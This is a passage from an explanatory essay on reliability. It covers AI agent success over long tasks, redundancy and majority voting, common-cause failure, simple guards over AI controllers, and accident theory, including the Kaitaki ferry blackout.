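where h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life like that of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

This model applies Lusser's law to minutes instead of components. It fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, any of which can cause failure, and that agents recover poorly from their mistakes.

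A constant hazard also implies that the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which can be tested against METR's data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.5 later fitted much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant hazard would then put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR estimated it at 27 minutes.

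### A hazard that seems to fall

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the same one that Weibull had used for brittle materials:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the time scale and κ determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. People who got through the first few minutes of a task seldom failed later, whereas the models went on failing at a higher rate. Larger models had lower hazards overall but no clear advantage in κ.

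In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant hazard rate in favour of a declining one. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it includes, so a better fit alone would not have settled the question. Ord was persuaded because κ was below 1 for every model.

The choice of curve makes little difference near the 50% horizon but a large difference far from it. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant hazard predicts 6% success on a task four times as long, while a declining hazard with κ = 0.6 predicts 20%. At 99% reliability, the constant hazard allows tasks of up to 14 minutes, while the declining hazard allows less than one minute. A declining hazard is therefore better for users who can tolerate many failed attempts at long tasks, but worse for those who need short tasks to work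 nearly every time.

METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, and each was the better fit for seven of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared. But Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates around one in 10,000 would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Until someone collects such data, estimates of the 99% horizon will depend mostly on which curve the analyst chooses.

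### What repeated runs reveal

A falling hazard curve can also come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard task with probability 0.3, and half the tasks of every length are easy. Its average success rate is 60% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 37.8% on three-hour tasks. Judged by these averages alone, the agent appears to fail 40% of the time in the first hour, 25% in the second and 16% in the third, even though its hazard is constant within each task. The apparent hazard falls because hard tasks account for a smaller share of the successes as length increases.

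Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this problem is general. If METR's curve is shallow enough, with an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, either tasks with constant hazards or tasks with rising hazards could have produced it exactly. Testing more tasks would make the curve more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Hamilton's κ describes how success declines across a collection of tasks and sets only a lower limit on the corresponding number, k, for a single task.

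Repeated attempts at the same task provide the missing information. In the example, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed is 81% if the task is easy and 9% if it is hard. The average is 45%, the same as the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. This match holds for any mixture of constant hazards, because with a constant hazard, two successes at length t are as likely as one success at length 2t. The matching length is shorter than 2t if the hazard rises within tasks and longer if it falls. Zhao showed that in general it is 2^(1/k) times t, so k can be calculated from the distance between the two curves.

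Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with about 42,000 and 24,000 runs, and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the estimates suggested a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. This held even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times, which prevents a temporary fault in the test equipment from making two runs agree. In the newer release, the estimates suggested a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models, but for none of the ten when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with real people.

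A model's repeated attempts at a task agree more often than chance would predict. According to Zhao, an analysis of METR's data found that in 83% of cases the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency distinguishes an agent that always fails on certain tasks from one that fails at random on all of them. Lusser's law, applied to a chain in which each step has the same small, independent chance of failure, describes the second kind. An agent whose attempts mostly agree is closer to the first kind, so the content of its task matters more than the number of steps.

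Zhao's result assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks does not change with length, and that a task that takes a person an hour resembles the first hour of a longer one. Without the second assumption, a value of k above 1 could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time while the hazard stays constant during each task. Zhao proposes an experiment in which agents repeatedly attempt the same task cut off at several lengths. METR's data cannot replace this experiment because they contain each task at only one length.

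### Human minutes and agent steps

Human time may also be a poor measure of the number of steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models barely changed as the time humans needed rose from 2 to 30 minutes, then increased steadily. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

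Khanal, Tao and Zhou (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026) arranged their tasks differently from Ord and reached the opposite conclusion. They gave ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They grouped the tasks by how long each would take a person: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and longer. The models attempted each task three times with each of two software set-ups. With the simpler set-up, average success was 76% on the shortest tasks and 60%, 51% and 52% on the successively longer groups. They conclude that reliability falls faster than a constant failure rate per step would predict.

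The evidence for this is thin, consisting mainly of two models, each compared with the prediction at a single length. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. If the number of steps doubles from one group to the next, tasks in the third group would have four times as many steps, and the product rule predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%. The model succeeded on 22%. The longest tasks would have eight times as many steps, which lowers the prediction to 11%, but Qwen3 30B succeeded on 34% of them, and the other nine models also did better than predicted. Over the full range, these models declined more slowly than Lusser's law implies, and most of the fall came between the first two groups.

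Khanal and colleagues attribute the decline to one mistake making another more likely. This cannot explain it in a strict chain, where the first mistake has already ruined the job. It could if agents can recover from some errors, since a confused agent may miss its chance to recover. But their results also suggest that the long tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of attempts at the shortest tasks and 25% of attempts at the longest.

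The type of work also made a large difference. Khanal and colleagues measured partial success as the weighted share of subtasks a model completed. In software engineering the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Lusser's law depends on how many components must work, and a long document task may have few.

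Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026, agents at the company succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. If doubling the length squared the success rate, the second figure would be about 21%. Success also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. This variation could produce a slow decline even if every type of task followed Lusser's law exactly.

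A horizon measured on one set of tasks should not be applied to another. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview with data on work inside AI companies, which imply horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist in the subject may be up to ten times as fast. Even so, a company that relied on the four-hour figure could greatly overestimate what an agent would do reliably on its own work.

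Khanal and colleagues recommend dividing long tasks into short segments and restarting the agent for each one. They estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, which is its rate on the shortest tasks. But 92.9% is the chance of completing a single segment. If a task has four segments and they are independent, the chance of completing all four is 0.929⁴, or 74%, which is lower than the 79.8% for the undivided task. Dividing the task can still help if someone checks each segment and has the agent repeat the ones that failed, or if several agents vote on every step.

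## The view that redundancy and checks can beat the weakest component

The weakest component limits how reliable a system can be only if the system cannot work without it. Designers can raise that limit by adding a spare that does the same job, or a check that catches the component's errors before they do harm. With enough spares and checks, a system can be far more reliable than any of its parts, as long as the parts rarely fail together.

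### Parallel components and majority votes

If the components of a parallel system fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure, so

R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Two components that each work with probability 0.90 give 0.99, and three give 0.999.

The formula assumes that one working component is enough. That is true of two valves that can each stop the flow in a pipe. It isn't true of two programs that give different answers, because something has to choose between them. The simplest remedy is to run three and take the majority answer. All three are right with probability p³ and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), so the majority is right with probability

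p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

With p = 0.90 this gives 0.972, the figure for the three spacecraft computers. With p = 0.40 it gives 0.352, which is worse than a single component. Voting helps only if each component is right more than half the time.

Majority voting among three components also helps good components more than mediocre ones. If each component fails with probability q, the vote fails with probability 3q² − 2q³. For q = 0.1 this is 0.028, less than a fourfold improvement. For q = 0.001 it is about 0.000003, more than a 300-fold improvement. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) therefore recommended using redundancy to supplement reliable parts and simple designs, not to replace them.

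They also showed that the placement of votes matters. Their example is a computer that has to run for as long as its average time to failure, which it does with probability 0.37. Three such computers with a single vote at the end would succeed with probability only 0.31. But if the designer divides the computer into 60 equal modules, triplicates each one and adds a vote after each, the probability rises to 0.95, assuming perfect voters. Each module works with probability 0.98, high enough for voting to help a great deal, and each vote removes errors before they reach the next module.

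### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Real voters also fail. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) describes this problem as "Who will watch the watchman": unreliable components would have to take the vote, so the design would need votes on the votes, and so on.

The mathematician John von Neumann solved this problem in *Probabilistic Logics* (1956). He considered networks of simple elements, each of which takes on-or-off inputs and produces one on-or-off output. Each element gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of everything else. An ordinary network of this kind can't be more reliable than the element that produces its final output.

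One of his two schemes makes three copies of a network and feeds their outputs into a majority element, which itself errs with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the copies are independent, the voted output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Suppose the designer repeats this at every layer of a deep network. If ε is less than 1/6, the error settles slightly above ε, however many layers there are. For example, elements that err 8% of the time lead to a final error of about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error drifts towards one half, which makes the output no better than a coin toss.

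That calculation assumes that the three inputs to every vote are independent, but they may not be in an arbitrary network. Von Neumann's full construction works for any network without feedback loops, but only if ε is below 0.73%. Each additional layer also roughly triples the number of elements, so a network ten layers deep needs about 59,000 elements. He called the procedure impractical.

His other scheme, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counts as "on" if nearly all its wires are on and as "off" if nearly all are off. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires and takes majority votes among groups of three. If 21% of the wires in a bundle are wrong and the voters make no errors, one restoring stage reduces this to about 12%. No single element produces the final answer, so the last element no longer limits reliability, and wider bundles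 can make the error as small as the designer likes. In Shannon's example, the majority elements err once in 200 operations, and a design that uses 60,000 of them in place of each one would err with probability 10⁻²⁰.

In *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, Moore and Shannon (1956) proved that enough relays (switches that an electric current opens and closes), properly connected, can form a circuit as reliable as anyone wants, however poor each relay is. This holds as long as the relays fail independently and each is more likely to be closed when it should be closed than when it should be open.

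A circuit of four relays can be more reliable than any one of them. The circuit has two pairs of relays connected in parallel, with the relays in each pair connected in series. If each relay is closed with probability p, the circuit conducts with probability 1 − (1 − p²)². If each relay is in the wrong position one time in ten, the circuit fails to conduct 3.6% of the time when the relays should be closed (p = 0.9) and conducts by mistake 2.0% of the time when they should be open (p = 0.1). Replacing each relay with such a circuit reduces these errors to 0.5% and 0.08%.

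Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis later studied how much redundancy is unavoidable in networks that determine whether the number of 1s in their input is odd. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, they proved that such a network, when built from unreliable elements, needs more elements than a perfect one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the size of the task. Logarithms grow slowly, so this minimum is much less discouraging than von Neumann's tripling at every layer.

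All these constructions rely on failures being independent. Von Neumann wrote that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he used the simpler assumption.

### Splitting an integrity level between two channels

Safety standards give designers credit for redundancy. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. A grade below A, called QM, requires only ordinary quality management. If two sufficiently independent components can each meet a requirement alone, the designer may divide the requirement's level between them. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, a C and an A, or a D and a QM.

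Suppose a car's powered door must not open while the car is moving. The door's controller could check the speed before it starts the motor, and a separate circuit with its own speed signal could cut the motor's power above walking pace. The door then opens at speed only if both fail. Engineers can build each to a lower safety level than a single controller would need, but they must also analyse anything that could disable both, such as a shared speed sensor. They must still integrate and test the combination to the original level.

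If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the levels of the two parts in each permitted split add up to the original level. For components in series, by contrast, the lowest level limits the whole. Adding levels resembles multiplying small failure probabilities, and it relies on independence for the same reason. However, the levels are not probabilities, so the sum does not prove that two B components are as safe as one D component.

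### A simple guard over a complex controller

The split into D and QM lets a designer put all the safety requirements on a simple component and leave the complicated one almost free of them. Run-time assurance applies this idea to AI. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify does the normal work, while a simple, conventionally built guard monitors it and takes over if the controller is about to do something dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted block of airspace. An AI system flies the aircraft, but an ordinary navigation system checks its position and an ordinary guidance system can override the AI at the boundary.

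If the guard covers every hazard, an accident requires both the controller and the guard to fail, so an accident is no more likely than a guard failure. This is true however bad the AI controller is, and even if the two tend to fail together. Engineers can therefore make a strong claim about safety without knowing the error rate of the AI, the least-tested component.

The guard needs a way to detect danger without relying on the AI, and a safe action to take. At a level crossing, track circuits can detect a train without any machine learning, and the safe action is to lower the gates, which causes only a false activation if no train is coming. The controller's code could be wrong in many ways without endangering anyone, as long as the guard has the right gate timing.

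A self-driving car is much harder to guard. Emergency braking can prevent some forward collisions, but Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories. A simple guard may also intervene too often. In one of their examples, the main system correctly recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard.

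A guard with better perception would make fewer such mistakes, but it would probably need machine learning, and engineers would then struggle to verify it. If it also shared the main system's picture of the road, neither would detect a pedestrian missing from that picture. The decision to hand over control can also depend on a learned component. The National Academies describe a car that is allowed to drive itself only on motorways in daylight and good weather. If the car uses machine learning to check for fog, that check will sometimes be wrong.

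### Successive barriers

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three layers of protection in nuclear plants. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds while it continues to operate, and a shutdown system stops it if it leaves those bounds. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, which engineers build and verify to the highest standard. Emergency shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, and the other two systems make them rare.

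The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a barrier, such as an alarm, a procedure or an inspection, and its holes are the weaknesses that let some hazards through. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes open briefly when a person makes a mistake. Others come from what Reason called latent conditions, such as poor design or understaffing, which may exist for years before they contribute to an accident. Bloomfield and Rushby note that an international report on the safety of advanced AI, prepared for a summit in Seoul, highlights the model.

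In terms of probability, a hazard passes three barriers with probability

q₁ × q₂ × q₃,

where q₂ is the share of hazards that pass the second barrier among those that have already passed the first, and q₃ is the share that pass the third among those that have passed both. If each barrier stops nine hazards in ten whatever the others do, one in 1,000 gets through. But hazards that pass one barrier may be unusually hard to detect, and understaffing could weaken every barrier at once. If the second and third barriers each stop only half of what reaches them, one hazard in 40 gets through. A barrier's overall success rate therefore doesn't show how much it adds behind another barrier.

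### A checker for the crossing code

The crossing company could add a checker that compares each program with its specification. Suppose the checker has a detection coverage of 99.9%, which means that it catches 999 out of every 1,000 faulty programs, and an engineer correctly repairs each one it catches. The code model still gets one program in ten wrong, but only one job in 10,000 now ends with faulty code. The toolchain's reliability becomes

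0.95 × 0.9999 × 0.9999 = 0.950,

up from 0.855. The code model is still the component most likely to make a mistake, but it no longer limits the toolchain.

| Share of code errors caught | Toolchain reliability | Specification model's dominance share | Gain from a perfect code model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.855 | 33% | 9.5 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.940 | 83% | 0.95 points |
| 99% | 0.949 | 98% | 0.095 points |
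| 99.9% | 0.950 | 99.6% | 0.0095 points |

Even a checker that misses one faulty program in ten provides most of the benefit. With the best checker in the table, the specification model accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and improving the code model further would add almost nothing to reliability. If the company switched to a cheaper code model that gets half its programs wrong, the toolchain's reliability would fall only from 0.9498 to 0.9494, but the engineer would have five times as many programs to repair.

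The checker cannot detect a faulty specification, such as the one with the wrong gate timing, because it uses the specification as its standard. To reduce the remaining failures, the company has to improve the specification model or check that model's output against the original requirements.

The company also needs evidence for the 99.9% figure. By the rule of three, the checker would have to catch about 3,000 faulty programs in a row to support that figure at 95% confidence. Since one program in ten is faulty, this would take about 30,000 ordinary jobs. Engineers could plant faults to speed up the test, but planted faults may be easier to catch than those the model makes. A flaw in the checker could also let through a whole class of faulty programs.

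### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues) reported using voting to take AI models through a far longer chain of steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate dropped to zero.

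Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, which the program passed to the next call, so no call had to process the accumulated text of earlier moves.

For each move, the program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other. An easy move needed only three matching answers, while a disputed one received more. Suppose each call is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

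pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For answers of normal length, the model made roughly one error in 1,000 calls. At that rate, making one call per move would almost certainly fail to complete the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance of success to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a lead of four would be enough for a task a thousand times as long.

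The program also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become muddled and circular. Long answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did remove some of the errors that calls had in common. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the program kept long answers and tried to repair badly formatted ones.

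The system solved the puzzle without an error, although one move took 18 votes. Some calls misread which end of a list was the top of a stack and proposed an illegal move. Two groups of these calls agreed on the illegal move but described the resulting position differently. The program therefore counted their votes as separate answers, and the correct answer eventually won.

The experiment shows that an AI toolchain can be far more reliable than the model that performs every step. But the puzzle was a favourable case. The prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Every move had one correct answer, which made votes easy to compare, and Meyerson and colleagues could calculate the answers in advance to measure the error rate and choose the size of the lead. They acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models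 could follow instructions over a very long task.

Many real tasks lack these advantages. Two correct programs for the crossing controller would rarely match word for word, so voting would require a way to tell whether they do the same thing. The company might not know how to divide the work into small steps, and a mistake in the division could spoil every step that follows. If the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one at even one step, more votes would make the wrong result more certain. Meyerson and colleagues report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version in which models also vote on how to divide the task.

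### What redundant components still share

Most redundant systems contain parts that are not redundant. Suppose three computers each work with probability 0.999 and a single voter also works with probability 0.999. The majority of the computers is right with probability 0.999997, but the system also needs the voter to work, so the whole system works with probability slightly below 0.999, no better than one computer without a voter. A shared power supply or clock limits reliability in the same way.

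Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated the voters too, so that one faulty voter affects only one of the three channels. But voters can also fail, which limits how finely a designer should divide a system. If each voter works with probability 0.999, the computer in their example is most reliable when divided into about 1,000 modules. It then succeeds with probability 0.988 and uses about six times as much equipment as the original computer. Dividing it further makes it less reliable, because the additional voters cause more failures than they prevent.

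Components can also fail together without sharing any visible part. A flood may reach both pumps, or two programmers may misunderstand the same sentence. Engineers call this common-cause failure and often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model. The model assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures have a cause that disables every channel, while the rest are independent. If each of two channels fails with probability q, both fail with probability of about

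βq + ((1 − β)q)².

If q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, shared failures contribute 0.00005 to the pair's probability of failure and independent ones about 0.0000009, for a total of about 0.00005. Complete independence would have given 0.000001, so a shared fraction of only 5% makes the pair about 50 times as likely to fail. The pair is still about 20 times less likely to fail than one channel alone. A third or a tenth channel would add almost nothing, because βq stays the same. Under this model, redundancy can never reduce the chance of failure by more than a factor of 1/β.

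Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, apply similar arithmetic to repeated calls of a language model. If each call fails with probability ε and all calls share the same outcome a fraction ρ of the time, a majority vote cannot reduce the failure rate below ρε, however many calls are made. With a failure rate of 5.5% and ρ = 0.12, which they chose for illustration, the limit is about 0.7%. If the model instead tends to be wrong on certain questions, the same correlation could leave a failure rate of up to 3.1%.

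The million-step run gives some evidence about the size of this limit. If its moves count as independent trials, the rule of three implies that the system failed on fewer than about three moves in a million after voting. Single calls failed about once in 1,000, so at most about 0.3% of those failures were of a kind that voting could not correct. This fraction is small, but it comes from one puzzle whose steps are nearly identical, and it applies only after the program had discarded suspicious answers.

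A checker can share failures with the component it checks. Anchan and Sen assume that a checker misses every error whose cause it shares with the model being checked. Suppose 5% of the code model's errors at the crossing have such a shared cause, perhaps because the checker uses a language model trained on similar text. The checker's coverage then falls from 99.9% to 94.9%, and faulty code gets through on about one job in 200, 50 times as often as before. The toolchain's reliability falls only from 0.950 to 0.945, because the specification model still causes most failures. If the company later perfected its specifications, these shared errors would account for nearly all the remaining failures.

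A designer who claims a small β needs evidence for it, and very small values are hard to demonstrate. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if they were independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby call this multiplication simplistic. Testing that joint failure rate directly would take about 300 million demands without a joint failure. Bloomfield and Rushby also see no strong reason to expect independence, since some situations are difficult for any system to interpret. They accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one, and that tests can support modest confidence in independence.

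A faulty specification is the extreme case. Code models that all follow the same wrong gate timing will agree with each other, so β is 1 for this kind of fault, and adding more models does not reduce the danger.

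## The view that accidents come from interactions, tested on investigated accidents

Calculations about weakest components, long chains and redundancy start from a list of components and the chance that each one works. Some accident researchers doubt that such a list includes the main danger. They argue that serious accidents come from interactions between components, and that a system can kill people even when every component works as designed.

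### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave this view its best-known form in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but that meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. They believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

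Perrow sorted systems by two properties. A system has complex interactions if its components can affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see, for example when one part serves several purposes. It is tightly coupled if a disturbance spreads quickly, with little slack and no chance to pause and work out what is happening. A dam has only tight coupling and a university has only complex interactions, but a nuclear plant has both. Perrow argued that such a plant will eventually have an accident that nobody foresaw, however well people design and run it. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

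This puts Perrow at odds with designers who rely on redundancy. A spare pump needs sensors, valves and switching logic, which create new interactions and can hide the first pump's failure. Redundancy could therefore make a system with complex interactions harder to understand, and so more dangerous.

Perrow distinguished system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated, from component failure accidents, in which one or more failures lead to harm along a path that the designers had foreseen. He considered component failure accidents much more common.

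Critics point out that Perrow gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is hard to tell in advance which systems are bound to have accidents under his theory. Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to have both properties and yet had few serious accidents. They credited training, constant communication and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the history of American nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory with the Berkeley group's. He found many near-accidents that fitted Perrow's theory better, although none had led to an accidental nuclear explosion.

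### Cook's claim about single failures

In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook makes the broader claim that hospitals, power plants and transport systems have so many layers of defence that no single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe happens when several small failures combine, each of them necessary. Such systems always contain flaws, which change as equipment, staff and procedures change, but they keep working because they have redundancy and people adapt. Cook concludes that looking for a "root cause" is a mistake, because an accident with several necessary causes has no single root cause.

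Cook's view resembles James Reason's Swiss cheese model, and it can be stated exactly in terms of cut sets. Cook in effect claims that every minimal cut set for a catastrophe has at least two members, so a complex system has no single point of failure for its worst outcomes. This is a claim about how people build dangerous systems, and a badly designed system could easily be an exception.

If Cook is right and each failure in a minimal cut set is necessary, repairing any one of them would have prevented that accident. Showing that a sound bolt would have saved the aircraft therefore doesn't show that the bolt was the only cause, because a completed inspection or a working alarm might also have saved it. To choose between repairs, an engineer has to ask which would also prevent other accidents.

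### Leveson and the Mars Polar Lander

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further than Cook and argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that an accident need not involve any component failure. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which designers, managers, operators and software all issue commands that should keep a system within safe limits. Each of them acts on a model of the system's state. An accident can happen when one of them has a wrong model and gives a command that would have been right in a different state.

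One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. The spacecraft was to descend on its engines and shut them off when sensors in its three legs detected the ground. The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and tests had shown that the jolt could make the sensors give a brief false signal, which the software stored. When the software began to use the touchdown data at 40 metres, it would have treated the stored signal as a touchdown and cut the engines. The lander would then have hit the surface at about 22 metres per second, roughly nine times the planned landing speed.

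The legs unfolded as designed, and engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals. The software met its requirements. A system-level requirement barred use of the touchdown data until shortly before landing, but it did not mention the false signals, and no software requirement covered discarding a signal received earlier. In Leveson's terms, the software had a wrong model of the spacecraft's state and gave a correct command too early. But the lander sent no data during its descent, so NASA's review board could call this only the most probable cause.

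The same thing could happen at the railway crossing. Suppose the train detector's specification allows it to stop detecting a train for up to a second, as can happen on rusty rails, and the controller's specification requires it to raise the gates as soon as the detector reports an empty track. Each device could pass every test of its own specification, and the two together could still raise the gates in front of a train.

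If written specifications count as components, the lander was an ordinary series system, because the landing depended on its software requirements and they were faulty. That is correct, but it would have been little help before the launch. Engineers can measure a bolt's failure rate by testing thousands of bolts, but a project writes its requirements once, so nobody knows the chance that they omit a fact about the legs. Leveson's method looks for the omission directly. Analysts list every command in the system and ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. One obvious entry is giving the engine-cutoff command too early.

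### Three questions about five accidents

Real accidents can help decide between these claims and the view that the weakest component matters most. For each of five accidents, the table shows whether one part's failure was enough to cause the harm and whether fixing that part alone would have prevented it. The third question, which barriers should have stopped the accident, needs a longer answer for each.

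| Accident | What failed first or most visibly | Was that enough? | Would fixing it alone have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry Kaitaki, 2023 | A rubber joint in the cooling system | Enough to stop every engine, but not to wreck the ship | Very likely |
| Container ship Dali, 2024 | A signal wire | Enough to stop the engine and the steering, but not to kill people on the bridge | Yes, but the bridge would have stayed vulnerable to other ships |
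| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One sensor on each aircraft | Enough to push the nose down repeatedly, which one crew survived | Yes, until another sensor failed |
| UPS Flight 2976, 2025 | A bearing in an engine mount | Apparently, after it had damaged the parts around it | Probably |
| Shell chemical plant, 2025 | Two valves that opened by mistake | Yes, in the state the furnace was in | Yes, but another mistake could have had the same result |

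### The Kaitaki: one old joint and six engines

On 28 January 2023 the ferry Kaitaki lost all power about one nautical mile off the New Zealand coast with 864 people aboard. A gale was blowing it towards the shore. In Baird Maritime's *Investigation reveals six safety issues linked to blackout on ferry off Wellington*, the country's chief accident commissioner attributes the loss of propulsion to a single component that was overdue for replacement.

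The Transport Accident Investigation Commission's final report, *Maritime inquiry MO-2023-201* (2026), starts the sequence slightly earlier. At 4.31 p.m. a generator driven by one of the propeller shafts shut down. This should not cause a lasting blackout, because standby engines can take over the supply. An engineer quickly started one, but a rubber expansion joint, a flexible piece in its cooling pipes, then ruptured. The ship's four main engines and two auxiliary engines shared one circuit of hot cooling water. Most of the water drained out through the joint, and within about five minutes of the first fault the running engines had shut down automatically to prevent damage.

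All six engines shared the same water, so the joint was a single point of failure for all of them. In 2007 the operator, Interislander, had commissioned an analysis of the ship's possible failures, which predicted that a failed joint would shut down the running engines and black out the ship. It recommended replacing the joints after two years of service whatever their condition. The joint that ruptured had been in service for about five years. It dated from 2005, so it was about 13 years old when the crew installed it in 2018. According to RNZ (2023), the manufacturer advised that a joint should be no more than eight months old at installation.

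The ruptured joint was not enough to wreck the ship, because the anchors stopped it drifting. The first anchor did not hold by itself. The crew dropped the second about eight minutes later, and seven minutes after that the ship had stopped. The bridge team estimated that it would otherwise have run aground in 12 minutes, and TAIC considered a very serious accident "virtually certain" without the anchors. Other barriers were weak. The ship carried written instructions for a loss of cooling water, which had happened twice before, but TAIC found no evidence that the engineers knew or had practised them. Repeated attempts to restart the engines used up the compressed air needed for starting. The two harbour tugs that came to help were not built or equipped to tow a ship in the open sea.

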